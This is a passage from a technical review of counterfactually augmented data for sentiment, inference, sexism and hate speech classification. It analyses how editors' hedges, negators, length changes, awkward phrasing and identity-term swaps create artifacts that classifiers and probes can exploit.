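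Some hedges weaken praise without reversing it. In another example from Kaushik and colleagues, the editor changed "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing", which is still faint praise. The review as a whole gets the opposite label because the editor changed other passages too. A probe trained on this pair may therefore associate "only slightly" with disapproval, even though the clause expresses none.

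Editors also add or remove hedges mostly when changing sentiment. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* used a word list to count hedges and found that one was added or removed in 39% of the review pairs, 13% of the hate speech pairs and 1% of the sexism pairs. A likely reason is that a hedge can turn praise into criticism but usually doesn't stop an insult from being insulting.

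Schmaltz found signs that revised reviews hedge less than the originals. In a classifier that separates original reviews from revised ones, several words used to qualify or concede a point counted as evidence of an original, including "but", "just", "still" and "only". "But" occurred 249 times in the originals and 203 times in the revisions, and "just" fell from 112 to 97. A reviewer might write that a film was slow but still held his attention, and an editor who has to reverse that verdict may find it easier to drop the concession than to write a new one. However, these words have many other uses and the counts come from only 245 pairs, so they aren't enough to establish whether revisions hedge less overall.

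In the bracketed example from Kaushik and colleagues' list, the original says that there is "hardly any action", and the editor adds "(or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)". None of the added words expresses criticism by itself, and the clause is negative only because "hardly any", outside the brackets, also applies to "reason". A model that reads context has to make that connection. A model that only counts words can't, but it may still get the answer right by accident, since linear classifiers had already learned to treat "minutes" as a sign of an unfavourable review.

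With its default settings, scikit-learn, the library Kaushik and colleagues used for their linear classifiers, discards punctuation, including quotation marks, before counting words. A "deep" view and a deep view therefore get the same score. In the printed example, only the editor's other changes, such as replacing "captivating" with "mind numbing", can affect a word counter's score.

BERT receives the quotation marks, but they aren't a reliable sign of sarcasm. Reviewers also put them around film titles, and Schmaltz prints one original review that already refers to "good" films in quotation marks. The editor kept the marks and changed the word to "bad". For a model that reads context, the useful cue is a quotation mark next to praise in a sentence that gives some reason to doubt the praise.

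Quotation has an even stronger effect on hateful text. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* mentions an editor who presented a slur-like statement about a group as awful graffiti seen that day. The edit keeps every hateful word, but the writer now condemns the statement. The researchers' word lists misclassify this edit.

### Where editors put "not"

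In the validation set, revised reviews contain only slightly more uses of "not" than the originals, even though inserting "not" is an obvious way to reverse a statement. Schmaltz counts 217 in the 245 originals and 229 in the 245 revisions. That is about one extra "not" for every twenty reviews, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The counts are so close partly because editors leave many negators alone. One reviewer describes a film as "not a slapstick comedy, not a heavy drama", and the editor keeps both negators because they describe the genre. Editors also delete some negators and insert others, sometimes in the same review. In one pair, the number of negators stays the same because "I would recommend" becomes "I would not recommend", while "not all 'good' films are American" becomes "all 'bad' films are American".

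Even so, Schmaltz's classifier used "not" to recognise revisions. It has 1,000 filters, each of which scans the BERT activations of a review and keeps only its strongest response. A word's score for "revised" is

s = Σ wₘgₘ

where the sum covers the filters whose strongest response fell on that word, gₘ is the size of the response, and wₘ is the weight that the classifier gives to filter m as a sign of a revision. A second set of weights gives each word a score for "original".

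Across the revised reviews that the classifier identified correctly, "not" had the highest total score for "revised" of any word, at 61.4. Much of that total comes from how common the word is. It averaged about 0.27 over 229 occurrences, while "terrible" averaged about 2.7 over 20. A typical "not" is therefore weak evidence of editing, but a few are strong evidence. The words "This movie is not a" scored 8.2 in one revised review, although they contain neither praise nor blame.

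In the originals that the classifier recognised as such, "not" had a total score of −7.6 for the label "original". The negative score means that "not" counted slightly against the correct answer. The word therefore pointed towards "revised" in both kinds of review, but apparently much more strongly in the revisions. The two totals are not on a common scale, and leaving out the misclassified reviews exaggerates the contrast, because an original with a "not" that looked inserted was more likely to be mistaken for a revision and excluded from the total.

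There is still good evidence that the artifact lies in where editors put negators. A classifier that only counts words gives "not" the same weight everywhere, and with 217 occurrences against 229, that weight could hardly help it recognise a revision. Schmaltz's classifier could use the word because BERT represents it differently depending on context. Editors tend to attach negators to the verdict, as in "would not recommend" or "never watch again", while reviewers also use them when discussing plot or genre and in passing remarks.

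Negators can predict sentiment even when originals and revisions contain equal numbers of them. Suppose 100 favourable originals contain 60 negators and 100 unfavourable ones contain 120. Editors reverse the sentiment of all 200 reviews, adding and deleting negators until the new unfavourable reviews contain 120 and the new favourable ones 60. The originals and revisions each contain 180 negators, so the total does not distinguish them. But in both sets, two thirds of the negators are in unfavourable reviews, and a sentiment probe can use that difference.

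Schmaltz does not split the counts for "not" by sentiment, so we can't tell from them whether this happened in the real data. In Kaushik and colleagues' lists, "never" and "nothing" are among the ten words that editors most often removed to make a review favourable, which suggests that it happened to some extent.

### The negation bias in inference data

For natural language inference, there is direct evidence that edits made negators more predictive of the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* examines examples whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't". Most of these were contradictions in the original data, and the share was even higher in the crowdsourced edits. The paper also compares models trained on equally sized sets of original or edited data, using two test sets in which negators are misleading. One adds the phrase "and false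 is not true" to ordinary hypotheses, which leaves the label unchanged. Models trained on original data got 57.5% of these right, and models trained on edited data got 49.6%. The other consists of naturally occurring hypotheses that contain a negator but do not contradict the premise. On these, accuracy fell from 63.3% with original data to 55.7% with edited data. Both drops are larger than the variation between runs would readily explain.

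Few edits may be enough to cause this. The researchers classified only 200 of the inference edits as changes of negation and 2,760 as replaced phrases. But Kaushik and colleagues, who collected the edits, list "no" among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they rewrote a hypothesis to turn an entailment into a contradiction.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to film reviews. A hypothesis is usually one short sentence making one claim, so a single negator can turn agreement with the premise into contradiction. A review makes many claims, and a negator reverses only one. If that claim is a criticism, "not" makes the review more favourable. The inference data was also biased from the start, because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label and often used "not" for contradictions. The film reviewers were not writing to a label. They may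 have used more negators when they disliked a film, but that would reflect how people complain rather than how they complete an annotation task.

Schmaltz's counts compare original reviews with revised ones, but not favourable reviews with unfavourable ones. They therefore don't show whether negators predict sentiment more strongly in the revised reviews than in the originals.

### Length

Inserting "not" adds one word, "supposed to be" adds three, and the bracketed clause about the first ten minutes adds eight. If editors mostly insert words to make a review unfavourable and mostly delete words to make it favourable, the unfavourable texts end up longer and length predicts the label. If they insert words in both directions, all the revisions are longer than their originals and length predicts only whether a text was edited.

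Kaushik and colleagues report no token counts or edit distances by direction for the IMDb pairs, and *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* reports none for the sexism and hate speech pairs. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* lists the size of edits and their distance in meaning from the original among topics for further research.

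Of the eight examples that Kaushik and colleagues print, four get longer when edited, two get shorter and two keep their length, for a total gain of 14 words. Seven of the eight turn praise into criticism, so the gain is weak evidence that unfavourable texts end up longer, but the researchers chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of edit, not to be representative.

In other tasks, editors inserted words more often than they deleted them. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* found 1,462 edits in the inference data that only inserted words and 562 that only deleted them. For yes/no questions, the numbers were 536 and 44. These figures suggest that revisions are longer than originals, but the paper does not break them down by label, so they do not show whether texts with one label are longer than texts with another.

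In the sexism data, all edits run from sexist to non-sexist, so any average change in length is also a difference between the edited sexist messages and their non-sexist versions. Sen and colleagues set no limit on length when they instructed two language models to make these edits, but they did discourage cutting. Their example is a 15-word message that calls it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good writing. They reject a nine-word version about "people" and recommend another 15-word version that makes the message approving by replacing "weird" with "nice" and both "ugly" and "good" with "beautiful".

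An invented example shows how much a small difference in length could matter. Suppose the favourable texts in a set of short messages are spread evenly over lengths from 10 to 29 tokens, and each has an unfavourable partner that is four tokens longer, so those run from 14 to 33. A classifier that sees only the length, and calls every text above 21 tokens unfavourable, gets 12 out of 20 right for each label, or 60%. If the texts are long reviews, with favourable ones from 100 to 299 tokens, the same four-token difference gives it only 51%. In general, if the lengths for each label spread evenly over a range of R tokens and the labels differ by δ tokens (with δ no larger than R), the best accuracy is

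½ + δ/(2R)

Comparing the two texts in a pair makes the length cue far stronger. In both versions of the example, the longer text is always the unfavourable one. Real edits vary more, but a probe built from the differences between paired activations has the same problem. Subtraction cancels the wide variation in length between reviews but leaves a consistent difference of four tokens.

Whether a classifier can use length also depends on its input. The logistic regressions in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* rescaled the word weights of every text to a common size, which removes most of the information about length. BERT and GPT-2 add a position-dependent vector to each token, so a probe that reads the activations at the last token could detect the text's length, even if the researcher didn't intend it to.

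## Unnatural phrasing that marks a text as edited

An editor who changes only a few words has to fit the new words into sentences that someone else wrote to express the opposite opinion. The new words reverse the sentiment but often clash with the words around them. Schmaltz collects examples from the crowd workers' and the researchers' revisions of IMDb reviews. Nearly all are understandable, but few people would write them unprompted.

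### Why small edits leave odd phrases

Some of the oddest results come from editing stock phrases, because their words depend on each other. One reviewer wrote that we need a certain time again "now more than ever", which a crowd worker changed to "now less than ever". A researcher turned an "instant classic" into an "instant film", although "instant" means little there without "classic". In another revision by the researchers, anyone interested in Scottish history "should go and avoid this film". The original had "see", and "go and" no longer fits because avoiding a film doesn't require going anywhere.

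"Highly, hugely not recommended!" reads oddly because "highly" and "hugely" lead the reader to expect a recommendation before "not" reverses the meaning. A crowd worker also changed the description of an actor from "absolutely stunning" to "absolutely bad". "Absolutely" usually goes with an extreme word, so a critic starting from scratch would more likely have written "absolutely dreadful" or just "bad".

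An edit can also break the logic of a sentence. One reviewer was shocked that an exceptional series like *Firefly* lasted one season while "garbage" like the *Battlestar Galactica* remake got a spin-off. The editor replaced "garbage" with "even better shows", so the reviewer is now shocked that a better series got a spin-off. In long reviews, whole sentences may conflict with each other. One review of a film about a chess grandmaster, after a crowd worker edited it, says that the acting is bad and that the film "lost my attention the entire time", but also that most people will leave the cinema feeling somewhat touched by it.

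The instructions make such clashes hard to avoid because editors were told not to make unnecessary changes, and smoothing the words around an edit can look like one. "Now less than ever" differs from the original phrase by one word, but saying the same thing naturally would require a new sentence.

Schmaltz describes distinctive phrases as not uncommon in the revisions, but gives no count and did not ask readers to rate how natural the reviews sound. Newer work on automatically generated edits often measures fluency with a language model instead. *iFlip* (2026), for example, uses GPT-2 to compute perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens t₁ to tₙ,

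PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it.

Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so a single odd phrase changes it little. Suppose an edit to a 150-token review lowers the probability of one token from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 and leaves the others as they were. The perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(1/150), or less than 5%. A classifier that looks for particular words and phrases can be better at detecting such edits.

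### Predicting whether a review is an original

A text's edit status is whether it is an original or a revision, regardless of its label. In 2019, Kaushik and colleagues trained classifiers to predict edit status because they worried that a sentiment model trained on both originals and revisions might learn to tell them apart and treat them differently. They ran the same test on their natural language inference data, where editors had revised either the premise or the hypothesis. The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier got right.

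| Classifier | Film reviews | Inference, revised premises | Inference, revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common class | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SVM | 67.4 | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 69.2 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BERT | 77.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 |

Using only word counts, Naive Bayes achieved about 70% of BERT's gain over guessing on film reviews. Much of the difference between originals and revisions is therefore in which words occur, and a classifier can use the words in an odd phrase without detecting that the phrase is odd. BERT's 8-point lead may come from how the words fit together, although BERT also differs from Naive Bayes in many other ways.

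The inference results are much weaker. Each original sentence pair has two revised versions, one for each of the other labels, so a classifier that always answers "revised" gets two thirds right. Only BERT beat that score, by just 3 points on revised hypotheses. The edits may still be detectable, because a classifier can pick up some real differences and still score below 66.7% on such an unbalanced set. A test with equal numbers of originals and revisions would have been clearer.

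Length is one likely reason for the gap. Suppose each edit has a 15% chance of leaving a recognisable trace, independently of the others. A sentence with one edit then has a 15% chance of containing a trace, but a review with ten edits has about an 80% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The source of the originals may matter too, since crowd workers wrote both the original and the revised hypotheses.

### A classifier that is almost a probe

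Schmaltz got slightly better results on film reviews with the same filter-based classifier that used "not" to recognise revisions. It leaves BERT unchanged and represents each token by its activations in the top four layers of BERT-large, together with a word embedding, which is a list of numbers that is the same for a word wherever it occurs. The two parts form a list x of 4,396 numbers. The response that each of the 1,000 filters keeps is its highest weighted sum of this list over all tokens, or zero if every sum is negative:

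gₘ = max(0, maxₙ(uₘ·xₙ + cₘ))

Here xₙ is the list for token n, while uₘ and cₘ are the weights and offset that filter m learns.

The classifier was trained on the 1,707 edited pairs, treated as 3,414 separate reviews. It was right on 79.6% of the 976 test reviews. Every original in the test set appears alongside its revision, so the plot, genre and actors' names could hardly help the classifier, which had to rely on what the editors had changed.

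This classifier is close to a probe because BERT's weights stay fixed, so any information the filters take from its activations was already there. But training also adjusts the word embeddings, so the classifier could learn from them that "terrible" suggests a revision, without using BERT at all. It is also much larger than a typical probe. The filters have about 4.4 million weights, while a linear probe on the same four layers, averaged over the review, would need about 4,100.

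The 79.6% therefore does not measure how well BERT alone represents edit status. Running the classifier once with fixed embeddings and once with no BERT activations would help separate the contributions. Schmaltz reports neither for this task, but the word scores suggest that BERT contributed something. "Bad" occurs 64 times in the 245 originals of the validation set and 61 times in their revisions, so its frequency barely helps tell them apart. Yet it was among the strongest signs of a revision in the revised reviews, with a total score of 43.1, while in the originals it counted slightly against the label "original". A word embedding is the same in every context, so it can't distinguish an inserted "bad" from one the reviewer wrote. As with the placement of "not", however, these totals cover only reviews that the classifier got right, which exaggerates the contrast.

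### The words that mark each side

Most of the words that mark a revision bluntly express disapproval. "Terrible" occurs 20 times in the revised validation reviews, "poor" 21 times, "awful" 13 times and "dislike" 9 times, and all four are among the ten words with the highest total scores for "revised". "Least", which occurs 26 times, is also in the top ten. An editor can reverse "one of my favorite films" by inserting "least" before "favorite", and the phrase "remains one of my least" is among the highest-scoring five-word sequences.

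Schmaltz does not list how often "terrible", "awful" or "least" occur in the originals. The scores show that the classifier treats these words as signs of editing, but without these counts, it is unclear how much of this comes from their frequency and how much from their context.

"Waste" occurs 22 times in the originals and only 9 times in the revisions, and the classifier treats it as a sign of an original. The lists of frequent edits from Kaushik and colleagues help explain this. "Waste" is one of the ten words that editors most often removed to make a review favourable, but it is not among the ten they most often inserted to make one unfavourable. "A waste of time" is a natural complaint about a bad film, but it doesn't fit easily into a sentence built around praise, whereas an adjective such as "terrible" can simply replace "great".

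"But" has an even higher total score as a sign of an original, though mainly because it is so common. It averages about 0.17 per occurrence, compared with 0.84 for "waste". It also appears in the highest-scoring five-word sequence for originals, "little bit, but it still".

The three revised reviews with the highest scores for their length were all favourable before editing. One originally said that an old comedy with Cary Grant has "great characters" and offers "a great look at life". The editor changed "great" to "terrible" in both places and introduced the phrase "one of the bad classic comedies". A reader might miss any one of these changes, but together they make the editing obvious.

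The classifier can also point to the edited words, although it was trained only on whole reviews labeled as original or revised. It marks a word as edited when the word's score for "revised" is higher than its score for "original". In the researchers' revisions that Schmaltz prints, nearly every word it marks is one the researchers changed or is right next to one. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the classifier finds the right place.

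### Negative reviews and the researchers' edits

The classifier distinguished original from revised text more accurately in negative reviews than in positive ones. Schmaltz also ran it, without further training, on the contrast set that researchers had written from the same originals. The table gives the percentage of reviews it classified correctly. "Negative" and "positive" refer to the sentiment of the text being classified, so a negative revision was originally a positive review.

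| Reviews | Negative | Positive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 84.0 | 73.5 | 78.7 |
| Crowd workers' revisions | 84.1 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| Researchers' revisions | 73.5 | 80.2 | 76.8 |
| Originals and crowd workers' revisions | 84.0 | 75.2 | 79.6 |
| Originals and researchers' revisions | 78.7 | 76.8 | 77.8 |

With the crowd workers' revisions, the gap between negative and positive reviews is 8.8 points, more than chance would readily explain. The marker words may explain it. Editors who made a review positive often inserted "great" or "best", which enthusiastic reviewers also use often. Editors who made a review negative used words such as "terrible" and "awful" where a disappointed reviewer might have described the problem or called the film a waste of time. "Great" also counted as a sign of revision, which may be why the classifier did worst on positive originals, since many of them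 would contain the word anyway.

Half of the contrast set consists of the same 488 originals as before, so the overall score of 77.8% is less informative than the score on the revisions alone. The classifier recognised 375 of the researchers' 488 revisions as revisions (76.8%), compared with 393 of the 488 that crowd workers had written. It was trained only on crowd workers' edits, so a classifier trained on researchers' edits might recognise more of the researchers' revisions.

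The researchers' negative revisions were much harder to recognise than the crowd workers' (73.5% against 84.1%), while the two groups' positive revisions were about equally easy. Negative revisions were easier to recognise than positive ones among the crowd edits but harder among the researchers', so negative revisions are not always easier to detect. The researchers may have used different negative words. In one example from Gardner and colleagues, an editor turns "the greatest film" into "the most horrendous film", changes "rich" to "low budgeted" and writes "less than beautiful". None of these words is among those the classifier relied on most. The overall advantage for negative reviews in the last row comes entirely from the originals.

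Schmaltz used this comparison to ask whether the awkward phrases came from crowd workers who were not native speakers. The crowd workers lived in the United States, but nobody recorded their first language or tested their English. The researchers knew the task well, and Schmaltz presumes they were native or highly proficient speakers. Since the classifier also recognised more than three quarters of the researchers' revisions, careless or non-native crowd workers can't be the whole explanation, though they may be part of it, particularly for the negative revisions.

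The result doesn't show which part of the editing process causes the trace, because both groups had to reverse the sentiment, keep their changes small, and work on someone else's text. Running the same test on reviews that editors had reworded without changing the sentiment could show whether reversing it matters. Running it on reviews that editors were free to rewrite could show whether keeping changes small causes the trace. Editors may also choose "terrible" simply because it is the word that comes to mind as the opposite of "great", in which case more freedom would make little difference.

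### Whether odd phrasing makes a bad test

Schmaltz argues that edits of this kind produce phrases that hardly ever occur in real reviews, so a model's score on the edited text is weak evidence of how it will perform in use. Schmaltz compares this with research on grammatical errors, where it is easy to insert artificial mistakes but hard to match the ones people really make. Because labelled sentiment text is available from many sources, Schmaltz recommends testing on a different natural collection instead.

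This argument is strongest when the aim is to predict everyday accuracy. Few film reviewers will write "should go and avoid", so a model that misreads the phrase will rarely make errors in practice because of it. But a test can also be useful because its sentences are rare. A model that has seen "highly recommended" thousands of times may have learned the phrase as a unit, while "Highly, hugely not recommended!" requires it to combine the words. Schmaltz concedes that unusual phrases can be useful test items, and that edits may be worthwhile where no other natural data exist.

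Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets for this second purpose, to test whether a model changes its answer when it should after a small change to a text. They argue that collecting more data doesn't help because the new data will have similar biases. That objection is weaker for data from a different source, which may have other biases. But polarity words such as "terrible" predict the label in other sources too, so it's hard to tell from a new collection of ordinary reviews whether a model understands the opinion or relies on these words.

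Odd phrasing makes a model's errors harder to interpret. Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has learned the task. In their experiments, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the researchers' revisions. Some of the errors on the revisions may come from not understanding the reversed opinion, and others from unfamiliar wording. People labelled both kinds of review about equally well, so the revisions are clear enough for a human reader, but this doesn't show which problem caused BERT's errors.

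More recent results show that edit size is not the main difficulty. In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), a sentiment classifier got 96.3% of original IMDb reviews right but only 84.8% of revisions by human experts. It got 95.4% right on revisions by the language model GPT-4o, which changed about the same share of the tokens. GPT-4o may have written more natural phrases, or it may have reversed the sentiment in more obvious ways. Asking readers to rate how natural both sets sound would help decide between these explanations.

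Another reply to Schmaltz is that recognising a review as a revision doesn't reveal its label. The test set contains 488 revisions by crowd workers, of which 245 are negative and 243 positive, so someone who knows only that a review is a revision can predict its sentiment correctly at most 50.2% of the time. A model could still combine edit status with other cues to work out the label. The reply also depends on editors having worked in both directions. If they had only made positive reviews negative, recognising a revision would be enough to know that it was negative.

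## Edits of toxic, hateful and sexist text

Hate speech requires both hostility and a certain kind of target. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, treat it as abuse aimed at characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. An editor can therefore flip the label by removing either the hostility or the target, whereas reversing a film review requires changing the reviewer's opinion of the film.

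### Softening, removing slurs and changing the target

The editor can soften the message. Common strategies that Vidgen and colleagues list include changing the sentiment, as in "It's wonderful having gay people round here", and negating the attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Removing a slur can be enough when it is the only abusive part of the text. For example, if a complaint about a late bus refers to the driver by an insulting name for women, replacing that name with "the driver" leaves an ordinary complaint.

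The editor can also keep the hostility but change its target. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* includes an example in which the editor replaced "immigrants" with "my brother" in a message that called immigrants the antithesis of hard work. The revised message is just as unkind, but it no longer attacks a group, so it isn't hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators made the same kind of edit, changing "black people" to "the local council".

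A target swap changes only the identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "women" or "immigrants". The same hostility then appears under both labels, so only the identity term predicts the label.

An invented example shows how the mix of edits matters. Suppose every hateful original expresses hostility towards a group. Editors give a share s of these texts a new target and keep the hostility, and in the rest they keep the group and remove the hostility. A classifier that calls a text hateful whenever it names a group gets all the originals right, but only the share s of the revisions. Its accuracy is

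½ + s/2

A classifier that calls every hostile text hateful correctly labels the revisions that remove the hostility but not those that swap the target. Its accuracy is 1 − s/2, where s is the share of texts in which editors swap the target. If that share is 80%, looking for a group gives 90% accuracy and looking for hostility gives 60%. The two are equally accurate, at 75%, only when editors use each method half the time. To classify every text correctly, a model has to look for both a group and hostility.

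Swapping the target of an insult can also change whether it is hate speech without changing whether it is toxic. Perspective, a classifier from Jigsaw and Google, rates whether a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. By that definition, calling one's brother lazy may be as toxic as calling immigrants lazy, so a researcher who uses such a pair to find a representation of toxicity would be comparing two toxic texts. A text can also be sexist without being toxic, because people can express sexist opinions politely. When Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested Perspective in *Call me sexist, but*, it did worse on the sexist tweets than every other method they tried, including a simple check for gender words.

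### How crowd workers edited sexist messages

Samory and colleagues collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but" and removed the phrase before labelling. They added tweets from earlier collections and statements from psychological questionnaires about attitudes to men and women. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each sampled text. A text counted as sexist if at least three of them found either its content or its wording sexist, and 1,778 texts did.

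The researchers then asked workers to change sexist messages as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. They paid 20 cents per revision. Workers had to be in the US, have more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 99%, and pass a test about sexism. Each worker saw why earlier workers had found the message sexist. The workers wrote 2,247 revisions of 1,303 messages.

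One example in the paper is "women are usually not as smart as men", which an editor could revise by deleting "not" or changing "smart" to "tall". Both edits keep "women" and "men", so a classifier can't use these words to tell the original from the revision. But editors added or deleted gender words in about four fifths of the pairs, based on word counts. One editor changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which keeps the objection but applies it to machines.

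Sen and colleagues later found that the sexism revisions differ from their originals by only 2.4 tokens on average, compared with 6.7 for the hate speech revisions. An edit of two or three tokens can replace a gender word but can seldom rewrite an opinion.

Workers also judged the revisions, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist. The workers agreed more about the content of the revisions than about the content of the texts collected at the start, with scores of 0.86 and 0.62 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Edited messages therefore seem easier to recognize as non-sexist than ordinary messages are to classify as sexist or not.

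### How trained annotators edited hateful messages

Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 annotators at £16 an hour and trained them over four months. Two experts in online hate oversaw the work. The annotators wrote the originals themselves in four rounds, trying to produce hateful or harmless messages that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round. The final collection has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

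From the second round on, half the new entries were edits of the other half, about 15,000 in all. The annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's response. Their guidance told them to

- keep the text realistic
- make sure it clearly fits the new label
- vary the targets, the types of hate and the ways of editing
- make as few changes as possible while doing all this.

The instructions put minimal change last, which may be one reason these edits are longer than the sexism edits. The third point was to avoid falling into a habit, and the instructions for film reviews and sexist messages contain nothing similar.

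Another annotator checked every edit, and an expert reviewed the doubtful ones. The researchers later found 18 pairs in which both texts have the same label. Their definition of hate excluded attacks on some groups, including men, white people and heterosexuals, so an annotator could flip the label by changing "women" to "men" and leaving the rest of an attack untouched.

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* doesn't report how often annotators swapped the target. By its word counts, about a quarter of the pairs involve identity terms, but the list used for that count consists of slurs and other hateful names for groups. The list could easily miss a swap from a neutral word such as "immigrants", so target swaps may be more common than the count suggests.

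Training and varied instructions didn't remove the annotators' habits. In the second round, several of them reused a fixed sentence that attached a negative attribute to one group after another. Some did this to cover many groups, others to exploit a weakness in the classifier. The researchers banned these templates. They also found that a model scored well when the same annotators had written its training and test texts, but substantially worse on texts by other annotators. From then on, about half of each test set came from new annotators.

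This is direct evidence that a model can learn how particular people write instead of what makes a text hateful. The evidence covers both original and edited texts, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from editing. Vidgen and colleagues do warn that editing can introduce unintended biases unless annotators get extra training.

### Identity terms become the strongest predictors

*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* compares logistic regressions trained only on originals with ones trained on both originals and revisions. The paper lists the 20 words with the highest weights for each label. The table gives some of the weights from the sexism models, where a positive weight counts towards "sexist".

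| Word | Originals only | Originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| women | 3.67 | 6.08 |
| woman | 2.39 | 4.31 |
| girl | 2.14 | 3.92 |
| men | 3.86 | 4.60 |
| football | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| people | −1.97 | −3.37 |
| person | not listed | −1.99 |
| adults | not listed | −1.74 |
| grownups | not listed | −1.54 |

Gender words already predicted sexism in the model trained on the originals, making up 9 of the 20 strongest predictors. When the training data included revisions, they made up 15. The researchers tuned the two models separately, so the sizes of the weights are only roughly comparable, but the lists changed in the same direction.

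The words on the non-sexist side show what editors wrote instead. "People", "person", "adults" and "kids" are obvious neutral replacements for "women" and "girls". "Grownups", "elders" and "rookie" are less obvious, and few people writing from scratch would use them as often. They are traces of editing, like "terrible" in the film reviews, but they mark the harmless class.

The change was even larger for hate speech. In the model trained on the originals, only two of the 20 strongest signs of hate were identity terms. When the training data included revisions, 19 of the 20 were names of groups or slurs. The weight of "Black" rose from −2.76, a sign of harmless text, to 2.29, a sign of hate. The strongest signs of harmless text now included "food", "cars", "cats", "dogs" and "foxes", apparently because editors redirected the hostility at these. "Racists" and "homophobes" were also on the list,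 which suggests that some editors redirected it at people who hold hateful views.

Samory and colleagues saw similar changes in their models and considered them an improvement. Their model trained on original texts relied on "Kat", the name of a television host whom many tweets insulted without being sexist. The model trained with revisions relied on "people", "kid" and "person", which they describe as closer to gender-neutral language. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* likewise counts gender words and identity terms as core features, meaning features that reflect the concept itself rather than quirks of one dataset.

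The argument for calling these words core features is weaker than for polarity words, because "women" expresses no attitude to women. A sexist message usually has to refer to gender, but many harmless messages refer to women too. A classifier that gives "women" a weight of 6.08 has learned the topic of sexist messages but not yet how to recognize the claims made in them.

Sen and colleagues found further signs of this in a study that pooled human edits with edits by language models. They estimated how much information each edited text gave a classifier about its label. Sexism edits that deleted a gender word were easier to classify than others, probably because the remaining text had nothing to do with sexism, while edits that added one were harder. In the hate speech data, texts made hateful by adding an identity term were easier to classify, and the researchers warn that such edits strengthen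 the link between naming a group and hating it. Their regressions explained 47% of the variation for sexism and 29% for hate speech, so much of what makes an edit easy to classify depends on other factors.

### One-way editing

Samory and colleagues had workers rewrite sexist messages as non-sexist, but never the reverse. This one-way editing links edit status to the label. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* used one revision per original and 70% of the data for training, so its training set had 912 revised non-sexist texts and no revised sexist ones.

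The researchers reduced the problem by using revisions for only half of the non-sexist training texts. Out of every 100 training texts, 50 were sexist originals, 25 were non-sexist originals and 25 were revisions. Suppose a classifier could not detect sexism but could detect revisions perfectly, and labelled every revision non-sexist and every original sexist. It would misclassify only the 25 non-sexist originals, for an accuracy of 75%.

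A less reliable detector gets some of the non-sexist originals right by accident. If it judges edit status correctly with probability a for every kind of text, its accuracy on the label is

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a

A detector that is right 80% of the time would reach 65% accuracy this way, compared with 50% for guessing. It would correctly label 40 of the 50 sexist originals, 20 of the 25 revisions, and the 5 non-sexist originals that it mistakes for revisions.

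The 80% comes from Schmaltz's classifier for film reviews. The figure for sexist messages could be lower, because a tweet with two or three changed tokens has few traces of editing, or higher, because replacements such as "grownups" and "AI" stand out.

The hate speech edits go both from hateful to harmless and from harmless to hateful, so knowing whether a text was edited helps much less in predicting its label. The training data used with them contain 5,096 hateful and 5,852 harmless revisions, and the originals are almost as evenly split. Someone who knows only whether a text is a revision can get the label right about 53% of the time. But editing in both directions doesn't solve the problem of target swaps. If one editor changes "immigrants" to "my brother" and another changes "my brother" to "immigrants", the identity term predicts hate in both pairs.

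One-way editing also leaves some of the old shortcuts in place. In an invented example, "football" occurs in 10 of 50 sexist texts and 2 of 50 non-sexist ones, so 83% of the texts containing it are sexist. If half the non-sexist texts are replaced with revisions of sexist ones, and the editors leave "football" alone, the word occurs in 6 non-sexist texts (1 original and 5 revisions) and the share falls to 63%. Editing every text in both directions would bring it down to 50%. The real weights fit this pattern, since "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25 but remained among the 20 strongest signs of sexism.

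Samory and colleagues limited revisions to half of the non-sexist training texts so that models would not learn wording found only in the workers' edits. But every non-sexist text in their edited test sets is a revision, so a detector that only identified revised texts would get 75% on the training mix and 100% on those test sets.

In Samory and colleagues' results, logistic regressions trained on original tweets from the earlier collections scored around 90% on similar originals but below 70% on the edited test set. Models trained with revisions did as well or better on the edited set, and some of that may come from recognising the style of the workers who wrote the edits. Samory and colleagues point out that these models also found more of the sexist originals, but a model that treats unedited text as sexist would find more of them too.

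Tests on unedited text are more convincing, because recognizing edits can't improve a model's score on them. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* reports that BERT's score for detecting sexism in a separate collection of unedited tweets rose from 0.56 to 0.66 when its training data included edited examples. The score is macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two labels. The paper also reports that performance on outside data eventually fell as the share of edited examples grew, possibly because the models began to learn cues specific to the edits.

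### False positives on harmless posts

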